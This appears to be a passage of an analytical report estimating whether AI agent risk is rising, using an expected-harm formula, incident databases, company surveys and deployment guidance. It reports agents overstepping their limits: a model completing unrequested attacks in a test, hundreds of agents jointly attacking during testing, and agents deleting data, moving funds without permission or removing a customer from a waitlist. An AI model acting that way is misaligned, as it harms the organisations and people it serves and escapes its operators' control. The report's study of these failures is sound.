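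AISI's simulation gave the opposite ranking. Astra completed unrequested attacks more than four times as often as Sol. Both results could be correct if Astra's training removed the particular failures that OpenAI tested for but left a more general tendency to exceed its limits. Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, suspects this. Transformer reports that he told readers a fall from a high rate to nearly zero looked like "whack-a-mole".

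The failure rate would also fall to nearly zero if the developer had solved the underlying problem, so the fall alone doesn't show whether it has. AISI's result gives some support to Greenblatt, because Astra still failed in a test that its developer hadn't designed. But Astra did improve on office tasks, which resemble most agents' work more closely than a hacking challenge does. OpenAI has since added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

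### When a lower error rate is not enough

A more capable model should lower e when the agent can complete its task with the access it has, because it is more likely to read the invoice correctly, choose the right supplier and ignore instructions planted in an email. Capability is more likely to raise s when an obstacle blocks the task, there is an unintended way around it, and no check stops the agent from taking it. A capable agent that reports the obstacle and stops does no more harm than a weak one, so good behaviour matters as well as skill.

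An example with invented figures shows how these effects combine. A weaker model makes ordinary mistakes in 1% of consequential actions and never finds a harmful route. A stronger model makes half as many, but in one action in 100,000 it gets into a system nobody meant it to reach and does $10 million of damage.

| Model and surroundings | Harm from ordinary mistakes | Harm from unintended routes | Expected harm per consequential action |
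|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 1% × $5,000 = $50 | $0 | $50 |
| Stronger model | 0.5% × $5,000 = $25 | 0.001% × $10 million = $100 | $125 |
| Stronger model, with unintended routes 100 times rarer | 0.5% × $5,000 = $25 | 0.00001% × $10 million = $1 | $26 |

In the second row, the error rate has halved, but the average harm of a wrong action has risen from $5,000 to about $25,000. A company that tested the stronger model on 1,000 invoices would probably see only the lower error rate, because it would have about a 1% chance of seeing the rare failure. In the third row, better training, fewer stray credentials or stricter checks have made that failure rare enough that the stronger model is the safer choice. A company that upgrades its agent's model should therefore review the agent's access again, even if the permissions haven't changed.

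## Whether the total risk is rising

Whether AI agents are becoming riskier may refer to the number of harmful incidents, the danger of each action, or the severity of the worst plausible outcome. One of these can rise while another falls. If airlines carried eight times as many passengers in larger, safer aircraft, there could be more crashes each year but fewer per flight, and the worst crash could kill more people.

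In the formula for expected harm, H = N × a × c × e × m × s, the number of harmful incidents is the product of every term except s, the average harm. The expected harm from a single action is c × e × m × s, which leaves out the number of agents (N) and how many actions each takes (a). The worst outcome doesn't appear in the formula, because s is an average.

### How a failure gets into a public database

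Public databases are the main evidence on the number of incidents. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes how incidents reach a database as a four-stage funnel. Somebody must detect the harm, recognise that an AI system caused it and tell someone who will report it, and the database must then pick up the report. Some incidents are lost at every stage, so the biases multiply.

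Suppose that half of the failures that reach each of the four stages pass it. The incident database records 0.5⁴, or about 6%, of all failures. If the share passing each stage rises to 60%, it records about 13%, so the count doubles even though agents fail no more often. Press attention can plausibly raise several of these shares at once. Someone who has read about an agent deleting a company's database is more likely to suspect an agent when their own data disappears, and a journalist is more likely to cover the story.

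Under the framework, sudden, dramatic and obviously AI-related failures are the most likely to be included, especially if the victims speak English and are vocal. An agent's payment to the wrong supplier at a small Polish firm would probably be excluded at an early stage. The fame of the company involved also matters. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), an analysis of 1,901 incidents, links OpenAI to more of them than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, but warns that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies.

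Most private failures stay unknown to the public because outsiders cannot analyse the incident records that companies keep to themselves, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out. Companies also seldom publicise controls that worked, according to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), so public records contain little evidence of how many wrong actions those controls stop.

### What the two largest trackers count

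The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Human editors review the database's submissions, which come largely from journalism and research.

Few of these incidents seem to be failures of agents. Self-driving cars were the most prominent group in the AI Incident Database's analysis of its reports up to January 2022. Since 2023, according to TIME, incidents linked to deepfake video have outnumbered those linked to autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation combined. Reports of people using AI maliciously have grown the fastest, rising eightfold since 2022, but these include cases such as deepfake scams, where the AI does what its user wants.

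The OECD's monitor has broader coverage and counted 435 incidents in January 2026. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it uses a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents (which caused harm), hazards (which could have) and everything else. The OECD does not verify the articles and acknowledges that they cover only a subset of what happens. It collects articles about an event for four days and warns that its system is likely to treat later ones as a separate event, so a long-running story may count more than once. It also changed its method in November 2024 and has been relabelling older entries, which complicates comparisons across that date.

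In a conference talk in January 2026, the OECD (2026) reported that AI incidents in the news were rising in number but stable as a share of all AI-related news events. This doesn't mean that the danger per use is stable, because the share is measured against news coverage rather than how much AI is used. The OECD's incident monitor also covers far more than agents. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (OECD, 2026) sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety and privacy.

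### Why a count is not a rate

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) tries to measure AI incidents relative to exposure, as epidemiologists do when they divide cases by the number of people exposed. For autonomous vehicles, it divides incidents by the miles the vehicles drove in California. Deepfakes have no such record, so it estimates exposure from the popularity of open-source deepfake software. It also corrects for reporting delays and uses Google search trends to separate real changes from bursts of public attention.

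For agents, the equivalent of a mile is an action or, better, a consequential action. Nobody publishes a total for either, so a count of reported failures can't show whether failures per action are rising or falling. If reported failures tripled in a year while actions grew eightfold, failures per action would fall by about 63%. If actions only doubled, failures per action would rise by 50%.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, compares incidents with use for AI as a whole and reports a falling "usage-to-incidents ratio". The ratio appears to be incidents per unit of use, since the paper says that overcounting incidents would understate the fall. But the paper also says that the AI Incident Database may be missing a growing share of incidents, which could produce a fall by itself. The paper's incident index also includes notices about online content in the EU,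 which provide little evidence about agents.

### Cyera's 188 cases without an attacker

Halamish and Tokarev (2026), of the data security company Cyera, came closer to counting agent failures in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*. They collected 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, taken from incident databases, the security press, research and online forums. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to pick out relevant cases and then reviewed the results by hand, which left 344 verified cases, including 188 in which an AI system harmed an organisation without any outside attacker. They found only 27 cases between January and November 2025, followed by a sharp increase from December.

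Halamish and Tokarev sort their incidents into three categories of 59, 22 and 137, which add up to 218 and match neither of the totals given, 188 and 344. They also list three separate incidents in which an agent stuck in a loop ran up a bill of $47,000, and some of these may be versions of one story. They write that PocketOS permanently lost some of its data, but Railway recovered it. Other examples rest on a single user's complaint, such as a report that Claude Code moved about 1,446 units of a dollar-linked cryptocurrency between two of the user's own wallets without permission. The collection also includes robotaxis that stopped in traffic, which most people would not call AI agents in the sense used here.

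Even so, it is good evidence that agents do real damage when nobody is attacking them. The largest specific group is 65 incidents of deleted data and destroyed code. If a third of the 188 cases were duplicates or mistakes, 125 would remain.

Halamish and Tokarev link the increase since December to the spread of coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenClaw, so it could come entirely from greater use. They also believe they see only a fraction of the problem, because companies keep leaks quiet or never notice them. That is plausible, but Cyera benefits if customers believe it. Two months later, Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) used the Hugging Face incident to introduce a product called Agent Guardian.

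*The Agent Incident Registry*, published in September, states that none of its counts estimates how often agents fail. Its largest block of records came from a single independent research site, and an event gets one record whether it has one victim or thousands.

### Surveys of companies

Surveys could reveal failures that never reach the press, but their results depend heavily on the question. Kiteworks' *AI Agents* reports that incidents had affected 65% of organisations. The survey in Stanford HAI's report, conducted with McKinsey, found that only 8% had experienced an AI incident in 2025. That survey used the OECD's definition, which requires actual harm, while a security survey may count an agent merely accessing a file it shouldn't have.

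Kiteworks sells data security software, so it has an obvious reason to publicise a lack of controls. It takes the 65% figure from another organisation's survey and explains it with figures from its own report, including that 63% of organisations cannot enforce limits on what agents use their access for. The 65% figure is weak evidence of how common harm is and no evidence of a trend.

The Stanford HAI survey is somewhat more useful because it ran in two consecutive years. The share of organisations that reported an incident was 8% both times, even as AI use spread. But among those, the share that reported three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. These figures cover all kinds of AI, and organisations can report only the incidents they noticed.

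### The break-even condition

Without a reliable rate, the formula can at least show how much safer agents must become to offset their growth. Let g be the factor by which the total number of actions, N × a, grows in a year. If the share of consequential actions (c) stays the same, expected harm does not rise as long as:

(e × m × s next year) ÷ (e × m × s this year) ≤ 1 / g

If volume grows eightfold in a year and nothing else changes, expected harm also grows eightfold. To keep expected harm steady, the product of the error rate, the chance that no check stops an error, and the average harm must fall to an eighth. Halving each of the three would be enough. Eightfold growth in a year means doubling every four months, so the product would have to halve every four months.

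Downloads of MCP's development kits grew roughly eightfold in the year to November 2026. Downloads are a poor proxy for actions, so the figure is here only to simplify the arithmetic.

The table applies it to the invented company from the first section.

| Case | Actions per day | c | e | m | s | Expected harm per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100,000 | 1% | 1% | 10% | $5,000 | $5,000 |
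| Eightfold volume only | 800,000 | 1% | 1% | 10% | $5,000 | $40,000 |
| Favourable | 800,000 | 1% | 0.5% | 2.5% | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Unfavourable | 800,000 | 2% | 0.5% | 10% | $10,000 | $80,000 |

The favourable and unfavourable cases use the same improved model, which makes half as many errors as today's. In the favourable case, the company also improves its checks and trims its agents' credentials, so expected harm falls by a fifth. In the unfavourable case, it leaves its checks unchanged and gives its agents more action tools and access to more important systems, so expected harm rises sixteenfold.

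The favourable case also shows why the three questions need separate answers. The company still has one harmful incident a day, but the chance that any given action causes one has fallen from one in 100,000 to one in 800,000. If the larger fleet also has a shared fault with a one in 10,000 chance each day of causing $10 million of damage, expected harm rises by $1,000 a day, back to today's $5,000, but the company could now lose $10 million in a day. It probably wouldn't see this risk in its incident records, because such a loss would occur about once in 27 years.

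The Hugging Face incident, a joint attack by hundreds of agents, is the best evidence that the worst plausible outcome has become more severe, since such an attack would have been hard to imagine with the models of 2024. But the incident happened during testing, with safeguards off.

### Projecting time horizons

METR's time horizons are the longest-running measure of what agents can do. In January 2026 METR estimated that the 50% horizon had been doubling every 89 days, using data since 2024. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, so the true doubling time may be a little longer. AISI, using the 80% horizon, and Anthropic later estimated a doubling time of about four months.

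The choice of doubling time matters when projecting a year ahead. Starting from 16 hours, a horizon that doubles every 89 days would reach about 275 hours of skilled human work, or nearly seven working weeks, while one that doubles every four months would reach 128 hours, or just over three weeks. The starting point is uncertain in both cases, because METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours in the spring.

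The effect of longer horizons on expected harm is also unclear. In Ord's original constant-hazard model, an agent with an eight times longer horizon is an eighth as likely to fail in each minute's worth of human work. If harmful errors fell in proportion, this alone would cancel eightfold growth in volume. That is about the most optimistic reading. Ord has since abandoned the constant hazard, and failing a task is not the same as causing harm. People also hand over longer jobs once agents can manage them. If the jobs become eight times as long, the chance of failing each one returns to its original level, and more work depends on the result.

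### Forecasts of adoption and cancellation

Gartner, which sells research and advice to companies that buy technology, made two widely repeated forecasts in June 2025. It predicted that agents would make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions by 2028, up from none in 2024. It also predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls.

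Both could come true. If the volume of actions was on course to grow eightfold and cancellations removed 40% of them, volume would still grow 4.8-fold. The real reduction would probably be smaller, since agents in a failing pilot project are likely to take far fewer actions than those in a successful product. Cancelling the projects with the worst controls would also leave projects that are safer on average.

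Agent vendors can use the first forecast to persuade customers that they are falling behind, and vendors of security and governance tools can use the second to persuade them to spend more on controls. Gartner can sell advice to customers worried about either. The forecasts may still be right, but they are not measurements. Nobody counts day-to-day work decisions, so it will be hard to tell in 2028 whether the first forecast was right.

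### What government agencies advise about staged deployment

A company doesn't have to accept a forecast about its own agents, because it controls how quickly it deploys them. On 1 May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced joint guidance on agents with five other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The full guidance is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026).

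It advises organisations to start with clearly defined, low-risk tasks and increase an agent's access and autonomy in steps. Early on, they can confine the agent to a sandbox or a restricted set of functions. They should keep evaluating it to decide when to widen its role, and reduce its autonomy and access if it fails. System designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. Until standards mature, organisations should put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

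One of its examples shows why the checks must continue after launch. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once. Other agents gradually come to trust its output. An attacker who compromises a minor tool the agent uses can then approve payments and change contracts, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent took the actions.

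The guidance is less clear about how far the stages should go. It says organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, but it also recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, which implies that agents will sometimes propose them. It sets no error rate or period of trouble-free operation that would justify moving to the next stage. The decision to expand depends on evaluations, but the guidance says current evaluation methods only partly capture real conditions.

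Low-risk tasks can also be hard to identify beforehand. Few people would have thought that booking a gym class needed a staged rollout. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cited the guidance in response to a news report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes. The assistant reserved places further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, and it could not undo the removal.

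How much a company can learn from each stage depends on its size. In the invented example, about one in 1,000 consequential actions today is wrong and isn't stopped. Before growing eightfold, the company might want evidence that the rate has fallen to one in 8,000. It would need 24,000 consequential actions without a harmful failure, because n independent actions without a failure suggest a rate below about 3/n. At 1,000 actions a day, that takes 24 days, but a smaller company whose agents take ten a day would need more than six years. The smaller company would do better to limit the damage a wrong action can do than to wait for statistical evidence that wrong actions are rare.

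### Whether controls can keep pace

One well-supported view is that models and controls can improve as quickly as use grows. An improvement to a shared model or classifier reaches every agent that uses it. Auto mode stopped far more planted commands than human testers did, and newer models have resisted prompt injection well in tests. Companies also seem to be becoming less willing to let agents' changes skip human review. They can also reduce risk without waiting for a better model. Removing an agent's permission to delete live data can be done in an afternoon, and can cut the average harm by more than a new model is likely to cut the error rate in a year.

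This view lacks error rates from ordinary work, measured the same way over time. Most of its evidence comes from single tests or single months, often published by companies that sell agents. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) separates the chance that a system fails from the chance that a failure then causes harm, much as the formula separates e from m. To measure these chances, researchers need either tests with known error rates or logs of near misses, failures that somebody caught before they took effect. Aviation has a mature confidential system for reporting such events. Operators of agents may have similar information in their logs, but the paper argues that researchers will have to work with them directly to get it.

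The opposing view is that reach and volume grow faster than controls. Companies have an immediate reason to connect an agent to another system or run more copies of it, while controls are often added only after an accident, as happened at Railway. The share of MCP downloads that Stein attributes to action tools more than doubled in 16 months, and more capable agents have found routes nobody meant to give them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners expect the combined risks to become harder to predict and contain as organisations give agents more authority.

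People who hold this view don't know how many consequential actions agents take, what private credentials the agents have or how much harm their mistakes cause. More action tools do not necessarily mean a larger share of dangerous actions, since most of the action tools Stein found support medium-stakes work such as editing files. Incident databases cannot supply the missing information either if they count a deleted folder and a deleted hospital archive as one record each.

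Regulation may provide some of the missing data. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* notes that the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems with systemic risk to report serious incidents. Those reports could reveal failures that companies would otherwise keep private. To calculate an incident rate, regulators would also have to ask how many consequential actions the agents completed without a serious incident.
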